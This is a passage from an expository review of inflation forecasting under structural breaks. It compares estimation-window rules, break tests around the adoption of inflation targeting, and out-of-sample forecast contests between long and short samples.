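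These experiments differ from inflation in two ways. They hold the long-run average fixed, so they contain nothing like a disinflation. They also make errors in the coefficients unusually damaging to forecasts. The equation implies that, before the break, the variable's standard deviation is about 16 times that of its shocks. The ratio is about 2 for an autoregression with a persistence of 0.86, the full-sample estimate for monthly American inflation. Even the "small" breaks are therefore far larger than the size at which dropping old data starts to help. The ranking of the rules may carry over to inflation, but gains of 30 or 50 percent probably won't.

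### Shifts in the average

Pesaran and Pick studied a shift in the average, which the experiments above leave out. Their artificial series has no persistence, so they could calculate the errors exactly. The next table gives the mean squared forecast error, as a multiple of the shock variance, when the last 10 of 100 observations come after the break. Averaging uses every window from 5 to 100 observations, and the discounting columns follow from the weight formula above.

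| Shift, in standard deviations of the shocks | Full sample | Post-break data, date known | Averaging over windows | Discounting, γ = 0.95 | Discounting, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 0.4 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.10 | 1.51 | 1.38 | 1.73 |

For shifts of up to 0.2 standard deviations, the choice between the full sample, averaging and discounting hardly matters. For a shift of one standard deviation, averaging removes less than half of the error that a forecaster could avoid by knowing the break date. Whether discounting does better or worse than averaging depends almost entirely on the discount factor γ, and the best γ depends on the unknown break. In an earlier version of the work, *Forecasting Random Walks Under Drift Instability*, Pesaran and Pick (2008) therefore also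 proposed averaging the forecasts from several discount factors.

The earlier version also shows why averaging works better when the break is older. In a very long sample with a tenth of the data after the break, using the full sample leaves a bias equal to 90 percent of the shift, while averaging over all windows leaves 67 percent. With half the data after the break, the figures are 50 and 15 percent.

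In practice the forecaster has to estimate the break date, which changes the comparison. Pesaran and Pick generated 10,000 series with ten post-break observations and dated the breaks with the Bai–Perron test. For shifts of up to three quarters of a standard deviation, averaging over windows beat testing by 0.12 to 0.16 times the shock variance. For a shift of one standard deviation, testing beat averaging by 0.24 times the shock variance.

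The advantage of averaging was about as large for a trivial shift of 0.1 as for one of 0.4, which suggests that false alarms caused most of it. This version of the test allowed segments as short as five observations, so after a false alarm a forecaster may be averaging only five numbers. Pesaran and Timmermann required at least ten observations between breaks and used a different criterion for adding one. Their test made forecasts less than 2 percent worse when nothing had changed. The models also differ, but forecasters who test for breaks should be careful about very short segments.

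### Breaks close to the forecast origin

Hännikäinen (2016), in *Selection of an estimation window in the presence of data revisions*, tested how the rules perform with almost no post-break data by placing the break at the forecast origin and scoring forecasts for the next ten periods. He based the experiments on American output and inflation, used an autoregression with a persistence of 0.5 as the starting point, and included the revisions that statistical agencies make to early figures. Each experiment had 10,000 series.

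The expanding window was the most accurate in about half of the 216 combinations of break, sample length, type of revision and forecasting target. The ranking changed little with whether the revisions added new information or removed measurement error. In one case, average inflation rose from 2 to 3 percent after 100 observations. In that case, averaging over windows raised the root mean squared forecast error by 0.2 percent compared with the expanding window, discounting with γ = 0.95 raised it by 0.4 percent, and a 20-quarter rolling window raised it by 4 percent. A combination of much heavier discounting, with factors of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, raised it by 7 percent.

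Mild discounting did better when persistence jumped from 0.25 to 0.75, cutting the error by 6 percent, while averaging cut it by 4 percent. Hännikäinen gives this case little weight because it implies an implausibly large change in the average, from 1.3 to 4 percent. That seems too dismissive for inflation, which fell by at least that much in the 1980s. A forecaster who fears a change of that size has some reason to discount old data a little.

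Inoue and colleagues also tested a break that came with only 5 percent of the sample left, using the same kind of equation as Pesaran and Timmermann. With 100 observations and a fall in persistence from 0.9 to 0.5, dropping the data before the estimated break made the root mean squared forecast error 6 percent higher than using the full sample. Their version of the test can't place a break in the last 15 percent of the sample, so it could not have found the right date. Averaging over windows lowered the error by 10 percent, and their own rule lowered it by 8 percent.

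Their rule did this even though its shortest permitted window was about 32 observations, at least 27 of them from before the break. A window chosen with knowledge of the true coefficients would have lowered the error by 36 percent. Much of the error caused by a recent break therefore cannot be removed by any of these rules. Averaging also looks better here than in Hännikäinen's experiments, probably because errors in the coefficients raise the forecast error so much more in this equation.

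### Changes between stationary and non-stationary inflation

Most of these comparisons use the full sample as the benchmark. A forecaster who already uses a rolling window must instead decide whether to let its length vary. Hall, Tavlas and colleagues (2024), in *Inflation forecasting with rolling windows*, tested this choice for inflation that stays stationary, stays non-stationary or changes from one to the other.

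They first ran augmented Dickey–Fuller tests on rolling windows of data. The test's starting hypothesis is that r is 1 in the autoregression, so that inflation has no average to return to. The test rejects this hypothesis if high inflation tends to be followed by falls and low inflation by rises. Repeating the test as the window moves forward shows when inflation may have changed from one type to the other. They then simulated series with simplified breaks and compared varying-length windows with a conventional fixed-length window. Varying the length tended to help when inflation changed type, in either direction, and made little difference otherwise.

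The experiments followed up a puzzling result in *Forecasting inflation*, in which Hall, Tavlas and Wang compared a fixed 60-month window to post-break data, two forms of cross-validation and the rule of Inoue and colleagues. They found no clear benefit from the more elaborate methods on actual inflation since 1999. They suspected that inflation had been too stable for the choice of window to matter, and suggested simulations to check this.

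The autoregression helps explain the pattern. If inflation is stationary with constant coefficients, every window estimates the same a and r, and searching for the best one mostly adds noise. If r is 1 throughout, inflation has no long-run average to misestimate, and any reasonably long window gives an r close to 1 and a forecast close to the latest inflation rate.

Old data can distort forecasts after r changes. Suppose inflation is at 6 percent when r falls from 1 to 0.5 and inflation begins to return to an average of 2 percent. The best forecast for the next period is 4 percent, but a model estimated mostly on older data still predicts almost 6. A fixed window drops the older data only gradually, while cross-validation can shorten the window once recent forecasts have been wrong often enough. In the opposite case, when inflation stops returning to its average, old data keep the forecast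 too close to that average.

The earlier paper describes a non-stationary series as a succession of structural breaks, and argues that this is why rolling windows helped in studies of data from the 1970s to the 1990s. If breaks come all the time, there is no single break date to detect, and a fixed-length window already drops old data steadily. This would explain why varying-length windows don't help in the simulations with non-stationary data, even though such data contain many breaks. The simulations therefore support a fixed-length rolling window over a varying-length one in such periods, but they don't settle whether either is better than an expanding window.

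In practice, it is hard to tell whether inflation has switched between stationary and non-stationary. Five years of monthly data are not enough to reliably distinguish an r of 0.95 from an r of 1, and a few very large shocks can make a stationary series look non-stationary for a while. Giannellis and colleagues' case for returning to rolling windows is much weaker if the shocks of the early 2020s were large but temporary and inflation still returned to the same average. Varying-length windows also adjust only after forecasts have gone wrong. Hall and colleagues consider them poorly suited to warning of a break early, and examined other methods for that purpose.

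### Choosing a rule without knowing the break

If there has been no break, the full sample is best, though averaging over windows raises mean squared forecast error by only about 1 to 4 percent. For small breaks, averaging is usually at least as good as testing, and it can't produce a false alarm. If the break happened in the last few quarters, the expanding window is hard to beat for modest changes, and averaging or mild discounting is a reasonable precaution against larger ones. Short rolling windows and heavy discounting do badly in this case. Testing and dropping the old data works best for a large break with at least about 25 observations after it.

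A forecaster who can't tell which of these cases applies should probably average over windows. The main drawback is a slower response to a large break, such as a disinflation, so it makes sense to shorten the sample when the evidence for such a break is strong.

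## Break tests around the adoption of inflation targeting

An inflation target need not change every feature of inflation, and the features that do change may do so before or after the central bank announces the target. The announcement still gives forecasters a known date at which they could simply start the sample, such as October 1992 in Britain.

### The arguments for dropping and keeping pre-targeting data

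Forecasters who drop the old data argue that the average and persistence of inflation changed with policy. Benati warns that forecasts from a model that omits these changes will move towards the wrong average, and at the wrong speed. He therefore rules out models with fixed coefficients estimated on the whole post-war period.

One argument for keeping the older data is that little remains without them. The Bank of England estimated COMPASS, for years its main forecasting model, on 60 quarters of data from 1993 to 2007, and inflation was low throughout. This sample contains almost no evidence on how firms and workers respond to a large energy shock. Benati accepts that the latest regime may be too short to estimate a sizeable model. He adds that a break in a large model may affect only a few important coefficients, so a test of all the coefficients together may miss it. He also notes that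 central banks routinely use judgement to allow for recent changes.

A second argument for keeping old data is that firms may set prices similarly under both regimes. The Lucas critique is a reason to doubt this, but the effect of a regime change may be small. Castelnuovo simulated Sweden's 1992 move from a managed to a floating exchange rate and fitted a simple Phillips curve to the artificial data. The change of regime made a statistically detectable difference to the curve, but not an overwhelming one in economic terms. Ftiti and Hichri (2014), in *The Price Stability Under Inflation Targeting Regime*, cite a study by Genc and colleagues that used actual data from New Zealand, Canada, Sweden and Britain. Inflation after adoption did not clearly differ from the forecasts of models estimated only on pre-targeting data. This was true of forecasts several steps ahead as well as one-step forecasts,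 which are an easy test because they start from the latest inflation rate.

### How a test for a break at an unknown date works

Researchers usually estimate the break date from the data, even when they know the date the target was adopted. If they test only at the adoption date, they may attribute to the target a change that happened two years earlier.

Benati starts from an autoregression with up to six lags. For each candidate quarter t, he estimates it separately on the data before and after, and computes a Wald statistic W(t). This is large when the constant, the persistence or the size of the shocks differs between the two parts by more than sampling error would explain. He leaves out quarters near either end of the sample, where one part would be too short. He then combines the statistics from all the candidate quarters:

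Exp-W = ln { average over t of exp[W(t)/2] }

The exponential gives most of the weight to dates with strong evidence of a break. A quarter with W = 20 adds about 22,000 to the sum inside the average, while a quarter with W = 4 adds about 7. The critical value accounts for the search over many dates, because among a hundred candidates a few will look like breaks by chance.

If the test rejects stability, the procedure places the break at the quarter that gives the best fit, splits the sample there and tests each part again. It stops when no part shows a further break, then re-estimates each date while holding the others fixed. The range of uncertainty around a date is narrow when the change is large compared with the shocks before it.

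A rejection shows that something changed, but it is much harder to establish what changed, which a forecaster also wants to know. Bação (2006), in *The Performance of Structural Change Tests*, simulated breaks in the average, the persistence and the shock size, and found that this kind of test performs poorly with the simple autoregressions that economists use to measure persistence.

### British inflation before and after October 1992

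The table gives Benati's results for retail prices excluding mortgage interest, the measure the Bank of England targeted until December 2003. The inflation rates are quarterly and annualized.

| Period | Average (percent) | Persistence | Typical shock (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947Q1–1972Q2 | 4.5 | 0.50 | 3.6 |
| 1972Q3–1981Q1 | 15.9 | 0.42 | 7.1 |
| 1981Q2–1992Q1 | 5.2 | 0.49 | 1.9 |
| 1992Q2–2003Q2 | 2.5 | −0.04 | 0.9 |

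The last break falls in the second quarter of 1992, with a 95 percent range from the end of 1991 to the end of 1992, which just includes the quarter in which Britain adopted its target. For the price index covering the whole economy, the estimated break is one quarter later. For consumer spending it is in 1991, with a range from late 1989 to mid-1993, so the break can't be tied to the target rather than to Britain's entry into the exchange rate mechanism in October 1990. The break in money supply growth is in 1990, and its range ends before the target began.

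Weighting the four averages by the length of each period gives about 6 percent. A forecaster in 2003 who used all the data would therefore have pulled long-range forecasts towards an inflation rate more than twice the current average.

Under the break-even rule from the theory of window choice, old data stop helping once a break reaches one standard error if its date is known, or about two if the forecaster has to estimate a date near the middle of the sample. Average inflation fell by 2.7 points in 1992, which is more than four standard errors, judging by the ranges Benati reports, so the case for dropping pre-1992 data when estimating the average is strong. The fall in persistence from 0.49 to −0.04 is only about 1.5 standard errors, and even that is an overestimate because the ranges ignore uncertainty about the break date. A forecaster could act on both results by letting the average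 change in 1992 and estimating a single persistence coefficient on data from 1981 onwards.

Benati also tested each feature separately. The tests found a break in the size of the shocks for all three price measures, but no break in the constant for any of them. The second result seems implausible for a series whose average went from 4.5 to 15.9 and back to 5.2. He then generated 1,000 artificial series containing the breaks he had estimated. When he tested only the constant, he detected a break in just 2 percent of the artificial series for retail prices, so failing to find a break with this test gives a forecaster very little evidence that the constant was stable.

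### Persistence and adoption dates in other countries

Benati's *Investigating Inflation Persistence Across Monetary Regimes* (2008) examined persistence again, in more countries. It found little or no persistence under inflation targeting in Canada, Sweden and New Zealand. In Britain under the same regime, high inflation in one quarter tended to precede lower inflation in the next. Benati also estimated indexation, the extent to which firms that don't reconsider their prices raise them in line with past inflation. His estimates were 0.3 for Canada and zero for the other three countries. Results were similar for the United States, Britain and Sweden under the gold standard.

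He concluded that the persistence in post-war American data may not be a fixed feature of how firms set prices. This weakens the argument that price-setting is the same under all regimes. If he is right, even a perfect estimate of persistence in the 1970s would be wrong for forecasting inflation under a credible target. Some of the apparent fall in persistence may still come from ignoring shifts in average inflation. Gadzinski (2004) found moderate persistence in 79 inflation series from the EU and the United States, and found that persistence is overstated unless the constant is allowed to shift.

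If inflation targets reduced persistence, it should have fallen around the time of adoption. Dergiades, Milas and Panagiotidis (2017), in *An assessment of the inflation targeting experience*, looked for a switch from non-stationary to stationary inflation in 45 countries between 1980 and mid-2010. They found a switch in 20 of the 25 targeting countries. The table compares some of the switch dates with the adoption dates.

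| Country | Target adopted | Estimated switch |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | March 1990 | Late 1999 |
| Canada | February 1991 | January 1995 |
| United Kingdom | October 1992 | July 1991 |
| South Korea | April 1998 | September 1984 |
| Thailand | May 2000 | January 1985 |
| Philippines | January 2002 | April 1987 |
| United States | January 2012 | January 1987 |

Inflation became stationary before adoption in twelve targeting countries and after it in twelve others. Dergiades and colleagues judged by eye that the two dates were close only in Romania and Hungary. Inflation also became stationary in 14 of 16 euro-area countries, Japan and Denmark. In a regression across all 45 countries, this switch was more likely where government was more effective, but no more likely under inflation targeting.

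That regression is weak evidence against targeting, because nearly every country had a switch, which left little variation to explain. The test also allows for only one switch, and a long, gradual disinflation can look non-stationary until it ends. Still, the dates are a serious problem for anyone who starts a sample on the day of adoption. A South Korean forecaster who did so would discard more than thirteen years of data that, on this evidence, already belonged to the calmer regime, while one in New Zealand would include almost a decade of data from before the switch.

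*The Impact of Monetary Strategies on Inflation Persistence* (2017) reaches a more favourable conclusion about targeting. It estimates time-varying coefficients for 68 countries from 1993 to 2013, and finds that an explicit target lowers persistence more than an implicit one, even during and after the financial crisis. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because targets could have lowered persistence at a time other than adoption. The official label may also be a poor guide to policy. Dąbrowski and co-authors sorted 36 economies by inflation persistence, into categories ranging from strict targeting to "uncommitted", and found that what central banks declared often differed from what they did.

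Once a country has been targeting inflation for some time, there is less reason to shorten the sample further. Ftiti and Hichri found no breaks after adoption in short-term or medium-term movements of inflation in Canada, Britain and Sweden. They did find breaks among the non-targeting comparison countries, the United States, France and Norway. But their data end well before the pandemic, so they cover only the years when targeting was easiest.

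### Why the break may not come on the announcement date

Slow transitions can explain some of the mismatched dates. Uzeda and Jones (2013) simulated an economy with rational expectations in which the central bank announces a change in its inflation target before making it, then ran the Bai–Perron test on the simulated data. The longer the gap between announcement and implementation, the further the estimated break moved from the announcement. The policy caused the break in every simulation, so a mismatch in dates doesn't prove that a target had no effect.

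Canada fits this explanation fairly well. Its first targets were for inflation to fall in steps to 2 percent by the end of 1995, and the estimated switch came in January of that year. South Korea doesn't fit at all, because its estimated switch came in 1984, 14 years before the announcement.

People may also need time to believe in the target. Duggal (2026), in *Targeting inflation expectations?*, a Bank of England working paper, compares two versions of a model in which the central bank announces a target and later implements it. With rational expectations and full credibility, expected inflation drops to the target as soon as the bank announces it. With learning, people revise their belief B about underlying inflation by a fraction κ of their latest error:

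B(t) = B(t−1) + κ × [y(t) − B(t−1)]

She assumes that people close a tenth of the gap between expected and actual inflation each quarter (κ = 0.1). Suppose they expect 6 percent and inflation falls at once to 2 percent and stays there. They would expect about 4.6 percent after a year and about 2.5 percent after five years. If wages and prices depend on these expectations, the first years of a targeting sample still partly reflect the old regime. Starting the sample a few years after adoption would avoid the problem but shorten an already short sample.

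Duggal then used forecasts by professional economists for 32 countries from 1991 to 2019 to compare countries that had just adopted a target with those that had not yet done so. Inflation fell by a small but statistically significant amount in the first three quarters after a target took effect. She also studied expectations for the year ahead, first removing the change that forecasters' usual reaction to their own errors would produce, and found that the new regime brought no clear additional drop over two years. Forecasters may still have lowered their expectations as inflation came down.

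She also tested whether forecasters became more or less responsive to their errors after adoption, and found no detectable change in most countries. This gives some support to using older data. If people learn about inflation the same way under both regimes, a forecaster can estimate κ using data from both, even though average inflation has changed. But the evidence covers professional forecasters, and the people who set wages and prices may learn differently.

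### Did the coefficients change, or the size of the shocks?

The United States had no numerical target until 2012, so the American dispute is about why inflation rose in the 1970s and fell in the 1980s. In the early 2000s, Timothy Cogley and Thomas Sargent used a vector autoregression (VAR), a model that predicts several variables from their own and each other's past values, and let its coefficients drift over time. They argued that the coefficients had changed, and found that inflation persistence rose in the 1970s and fell afterwards.

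Cogley and Sargent's first version held the size of the shocks fixed, and critics, including Christopher Sims, objected that this could make volatile years look like changes in the coefficients. In *Drifts and Volatilities* (2005), Cogley and Sargent added stochastic volatility, which lets the typical size of shocks change over time, and still found the rise and fall in persistence. They also showed that most of the tests economists had used to detect changing coefficients would usually miss the kind of drift they estimated, much as the British tests missed breaks in the constant.

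Sims and Tao Zha took the other side in *Were There Regime Switches in U.S. Monetary Policy?* (2006). They compared models that switch between a few regimes, and the best-fitting one let only the size of the shocks change. Among models that also let coefficients change, the best one limited the changes to the central bank's policy rule. Its regimes roughly matched the periods in which most observers think policy differed, but the differences were too small to explain the rise and fall of inflation. Giorgio Primiceri's *Time Varying Structural Vector Autoregressions and Monetary Policy* (2005) let both coefficients and shock sizes vary. He found that the Federal Reserve came to respond more aggressively to inflation and unemployment, but that this had little effect on the rest of the economy. Shocks unrelated to interest-rate policy explained more of the high inflation.

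The answer strongly affects how much old data can help. If only the size of the shocks changed, British data from the 1970s would add very little to an estimate of average inflation. With the shock sizes above, the best weights would count a quarter from the 1970s about one sixty-fifth as much as a quarter under targeting, and a quarter from 1981–1992 about a fifth as much.

If only the size of the shocks changed, as Sims and Zha argue, a 1970s quarter would be as useful as a recent one for estimating persistence. Larger shocks add noise, but they also push inflation further from its average, which makes it easier to see how quickly inflation returns. In a first-order autoregression, these two effects exactly offset each other, provided the forecaster weights each period according to the size of its shocks. If Cogley and Sargent are right that persistence itself changed, the same quarters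 give a precise estimate of a coefficient that no longer applies, and the forecaster must again trade bias against variance.

Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts that the size of the shocks changed. They still disagree about whether the coefficients changed, partly because a single national series contains too little information to settle the question. Failing to find a change in the coefficients therefore does not prove that they stayed the same.

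### Using many regions and industries to make up for few years

More years of data may bring in another regime, but more series from the same years don't have this drawback. Smith, Timmermann and Wright (2023), in *Breaks in the Phillips Curve*, estimated breaks in panels, which are data sets that follow many industries, cities or countries at once. For American cities, the equation is

y(i,t) = a(i) + g(t) + r·y(i,t−1) + b·u(i,t−1) + e(i,t)

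where y(i,t) is inflation in city i in year t and u is the city's unemployment rate. Each city has its own constant a(i), and each year has an effect g(t) common to all cities. The coefficients r and b are the same in every city but can change at a break.

Successful policy can hide the Phillips curve, and the year effects, g(t), help with this problem. The Federal Reserve responds to national inflation, not to inflation in Denver, so once g(t) has absorbed what all cities share, the remaining differences between cities show how unemployment affects prices. In the table of estimated slopes, −0.29 means that one extra percentage point of unemployment lowers inflation by 0.29 percentage points.

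| Panel | Years | Breaks | Slope in each regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 US spending categories | 1959–2022 | 1972, 2001 | −0.51, −0.87, about 0 |
| 31 US consumer price categories | 1954–2022 | 1971, 2001 | −0.77, −1.56, 0.02 |
| 22 US cities | 1980–2022 | 2000 | −0.29, −0.25 |
| 28 EU countries | 1986–2021 | 2004 | −0.72, −0.09 |

When Smith and colleagues tested the spending categories and the cities one series at a time, they found no breaks. They also found none in the spending categories when they used the whole panel but let each series have its own slope. The panel's extra power to detect breaks therefore depends on assuming that a break changes every series in much the same way. They also set the expected frequency of breaks to about one every twenty years, because settings that allowed frequent breaks produced noisy regimes that were hard to interpret. The break dates are precise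 only under these assumptions.

In the American industry data the Phillips curve disappears after 2001, while in the city data it hardly changes. One likely reason is that most of the period has no separate unemployment rate for each industry, so Smith and colleagues had to use the national rate and leave out year effects. Good policy may therefore still be masking the slope in the industry estimates. The city data also start in 1980, missing the 1970s, and the industry slopes are flatter too when estimated from 1980 onwards. But policy can't be the whole explanation, since the EU estimates include year effects and still show a large flattening, especially in poorer countries.

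None of these dates points to the adoption of a target. The American break around 2000 came more than a decade before the United States adopted one, and it coincided with the growth of Chinese imports. The slope went from −0.41 to −0.29 in cities in states with above-median exposure to those imports, but barely moved in the other cities, from −0.19 to −0.18. A forecaster who splits the sample only where monetary policy changed could miss a break like this.

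The panel also includes many cases of very low unemployment, which has been rare in the United States as a whole since the late 1960s but common in individual cities. *Nonlinear Phillips Curves* (Smith, Timmermann and Wright, 2024) lets the slope differ when a city's unemployment is below 5 percent. Above 5 percent, the slope flattened from −0.26 before the break to −0.18 after it. Below 5 percent, it barely changed, going from −0.48 to −0.46. A single model estimated on all the years gives a slope of −0.38 below 5 percent, so ignoring the break understates how strongly inflation responds when unemployment is very low.

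Without the regional panel, a forecaster using national data would need data from the 1960s to estimate that slope. But the panel can't replace old data for everything, because the year effects that remove the influence of policy also remove average inflation and any shock that hits all cities equally, such as a national rise in energy prices. A forecaster can estimate the slope from recent regional data and the average from the targeting years, but neither source shows how a large energy shock spreads through national wages and prices.

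## Forecast contests between long and short samples before 2020

Statistical tests can detect a break that barely affects forecasts and miss one that makes them much worse. Researchers have therefore run out-of-sample forecast tests on actual inflation data, mostly from the United States. They usually divide a model's root mean squared forecast error by that of a simple benchmark, so a ratio of 0.90 means the model's error was 10 percent smaller. If they use mean squared errors instead, the same result is reported as 0.81.

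Very few of these contests compare models that differ only in the starting date of their samples. The models also tend to differ in their predictors or in how much their coefficients can change over time, so much of the evidence on sample length is indirect.

### The Phillips curve's uneven record

Clark and McCracken asked why the output gap, the difference between output and its estimated sustainable level, explains past American inflation so well but forecasts it so erratically. Over their whole sample, the coefficient on the gap was significant at the 1 percent level for all four combinations of price index and gap measure. For two of these combinations, the table gives the Phillips curve's root mean squared forecast error relative to that of an autoregression, using expanding-window forecasts for 1977–2001.

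| Prices and gap measure | Quarters ahead | 1977–84 | 1985–92 | 1993–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP prices, Congressional Budget Office gap | 1 | 0.973 | 0.947 | 0.995 |
| GDP prices, Congressional Budget Office gap | 4 | 0.897 | 0.841 | 1.070 |
| Core consumer prices, gap from a smooth trend | 1 | 0.951 | 1.025 | 1.009 |
| Core consumer prices, gap from a smooth trend | 4 | 0.978 | 1.230 | 0.925 |

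The gap significantly lowered errors in forecasts of GDP prices until the 1990s, then stopped helping. It made year-ahead forecasts of core consumer prices 23 percent worse in 1985–92 but improved them again afterwards. A forecaster who judged the model on any one of these periods could easily have been wrong about the next.

Some of this could be luck. To measure how much, Clark and McCracken simulated an economy in which the gap always affects inflation in the same way. For core consumer prices and the Congressional Budget Office's gap, 90 percent of the simulated year-ahead ratios for 1977–2001 fell between 0.79 and 1.03. So even with a real, stable relation and 25 years of forecasts, the better model sometimes forecasts less accurately, and a difference of 5 percent between models could be luck. But the actual ratios for the same pair of series in 1993–2001 were far above the simulated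 range, so luck couldn't explain everything.

Of the breaks Clark and McCracken simulated, only a break in inflation's response to the output gap reproduced the pattern. When they set this response to zero from 1994 in simulations of GDP prices, the chance of finding that the gap significantly improved one-quarter-ahead forecasts fell from 80 percent in 1977–84 to 47 percent in 1993–2001. A standard break test detected the change in only 26 percent of the simulated series, so a forecaster who waited for a significant test result would usually have kept the old coefficient.

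The explanation is plausible but not proven. Clark and McCracken acknowledge that they tried many break dates and reported the ones that fitted best. For GDP prices, the estimated response fell only slightly after 1994, but they considered the estimate imprecise enough to use zero instead, as the explanation required.

The obvious remedy, a rolling window, gave results similar to the expanding one. This is weaker evidence against short samples than it seems, because the rolling window covered 74 quarters. If the break came in 1994, more than half the data in the window at the end of 2001 still came from before the break. Letting the coefficients drift didn't improve the forecasts either.

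Combining forecasts looked more promising. One test measures whether averaging the autoregression's forecasts with those from the Phillips curve would improve them. In 16 of 48 comparisons, this test gave a significant result even though the Phillips curve alone was not significantly more accurate than the autoregression.

### A model that sets its own memory

In *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?* (2007), Stock and Watson proposed a model that largely avoids the choice of a starting date. It splits inflation into a trend that drifts and noise that passes within the quarter:

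y(t) = trend(t) + σ(t)·e(t)

trend(t) = trend(t−1) + ω(t)·v(t)

Here e(t) and v(t) are independent shocks with standard deviation 1, σ(t) is the typical size of the noise, and ω(t) is the typical size of a step in the trend. Both sizes can change randomly from quarter to quarter, which is called stochastic volatility. The forecast for every future quarter is the latest estimate of the trend, because the model has no fixed average to which inflation returns.

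Each new inflation figure moves the estimated trend by a fraction K of the surprise, as in Duggal's learning rule, but here K depends on the two volatilities. If σ and ω have been steady for a while, K satisfies K²/(1−K) = ω²/σ². The more the trend moves relative to the noise, the larger K is and the more weight the estimate puts on recent quarters.

Suppose the estimated trend is 2 percent and inflation comes in at 6 percent. The table compares a turbulent period with a calm one. The effective sample size is calculated the same way as for exponential discounting.

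| Period | ω | σ | K | Weight on the last four quarters | Effective sample | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 98% | 2 quarters | 4.5 |
| Calm | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.18 | 55% | 10 quarters | 2.7 |

Even in the calm period, data more than ten years old together get only 0.03 percent of the weight in the estimated trend, so starting the sample in 1960 rather than 1985 hardly changes the forecast. Old data still have some influence on the estimated volatilities, but that influence fades too.

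Stock and Watson found that the trend in US inflation moved in large steps in the 1970s and early 1980s and in much smaller ones afterwards. This helped to explain why inflation had become easier to forecast in one sense and harder in another. Once the trend had almost stopped moving, there was little left to predict, so forecast errors were smaller but elaborate models struggled to beat simple ones.

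The drawback appears when a calm period ends. If inflation stays at 6 percent for four quarters and K stays at 0.18, the forecast reaches only 4.2 percent, compared with 5.9 percent in the turbulent case. In practice, a run of surprises in the same direction raises the estimate of ω and therefore K, but the first large surprise after a long calm looks mostly like noise.

### Breaks and many predictors in real time

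Stock and Watson's model became the standard benchmark. Groen, Paap and Ravazzolo compared twelve other models with it in *Real-Time Inflation Forecasting in a Changing World* (2009, revised 2012). They forecast two American price indexes, one for consumer spending and one for GDP, using real-time data and an expanding window that began in 1960.

Their main models average over regressions with different combinations of 15 predictors and four past values of inflation, giving more weight to the combinations that the data support. In any quarter, each coefficient either stays the same or jumps by a random amount, and so does the size of the shocks. Old data therefore keep their influence on a coefficient until the model estimates a break in it. The table gives root mean squared errors for forecasts one year ahead, relative to Stock and Watson's model. One asterisk marks an improvement significant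 at the 10 percent level, and two asterisks mark significance at the 5 percent level.

| Model | Consumer spending prices, 1980–2011 | Consumer spending prices, 1985–2011 | GDP prices, 1980–2011 | GDP prices, 1985–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many predictors, no breaks | 1.37 | 1.13 | 1.63 | 1.19 |
| Many predictors, breaks in shock size | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| Many predictors, breaks in coefficients | 1.13 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 0.96 |
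| Many predictors, both kinds of break | 1.00 | 0.88* | 0.99 | 0.85* |
| Past inflation only, both kinds of break | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Autoregression with fixed coefficients | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Average of the last four quarters | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88** |

The model with many predictors, fixed coefficients and data back to 1960 clearly forecast poorly. Allowing both kinds of break made it one of the best models after 1985. A model with breaks but only past inflation as a predictor gained just 2 to 4 percent, so the additional predictors mattered as well as the breaks.

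The simplest long-sample model, a fixed autoregression estimated on all the data, did surprisingly well. Its forecasts a year ahead were at most 8 percent worse than those of Stock and Watson's model, and none of the four differences is statistically significant. Old data seem to do most harm when a model has many coefficients that can be wrong.

None of the gains is very secure. For forecasts starting in 1980, none of the twelve rivals significantly beat the benchmark a year ahead on either index. For those starting in 1985, 5 of the 24 comparisons were significant at the 10 percent level, but two or three would be expected by chance if all the models were equally good. The benchmark also benefited from later data. Groen and colleagues kept its setting for how fast the volatilities can change, which Stock and Watson had chosen to fit inflation from 1955 to 2004 and which a forecaster in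 1985 could not have known.

The estimated breaks do not look like rare changes of monetary regime. In the model with both kinds of break, the constant had about a 1 percent chance of breaking in any quarter. The coefficients on the predictors had an average chance of 13 percent in the models for the current quarter and around 20 percent in those for a year ahead. The response of consumer spending prices to oil kept changing, with a break about once a year, so a post-break sample would contain about four quarterly observations.

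Allowing for breaks in shock size helped more with the range around the forecast than with the central forecast. Groen and colleagues scored each model's probability distribution by its distance from the outcome. For GDP prices from 1985, the average of the last four quarters was 12 percent better than the benchmark as a central forecast, but its distribution scored 56 percent worse. Its ranges were probably too wide for the calm decades because they used a single shock size estimated from data going back to 1960. For forecasts a year ahead, the model with both kinds of break improved the distribution score by 16 to 17 percent, and the improvement was significant at the 5 percent level for both indexes.

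There is less evidence for Britain. In *Forecasting UK GDP growth and inflation under structural change* (2014), Barnett, Mumtaz and Theodoridis compared many time-varying-parameter models and found that letting parameters change could bring large and statistically significant gains in forecast accuracy. This is consistent with Benati's finding that average British inflation shifted substantially, since such shifts can make forecasts from fixed coefficients inaccurate. But the result supports models that adapt, which may still use long samples, and does not show that a short sample would have done as well.

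### Starting in 1959 or in 1984

Tian's *Forecasting Under Structural Break Uncertainty* makes the most direct comparison of starting dates. It uses a Phillips curve with unemployment to forecast the change in American core consumer price inflation over the next 12 months, for outcomes from July 1997 to June 2007. The table shows mean squared forecast errors for the version with one lag of each variable, relative to a benchmark that predicts no change.

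| Method | Level of unemployment, data from 1959 | Level of unemployment, data from 1984 | Change in unemployment, data from 1959 | Change in unemployment, data from 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding window | 2.31 | 1.02 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Rolling window | 2.54 | 1.10 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Data after the last estimated break | 1.01 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Plain average over starting dates | 1.42 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
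| Average favouring later starting dates | 1.02 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Starting the sample in 1984 instead of 1959 more than halved the mean squared forecast error when the equation used the level of unemployment. But when the equation used the 12-month change in unemployment, the expanding window forecast better with the earlier 25 years of data included.

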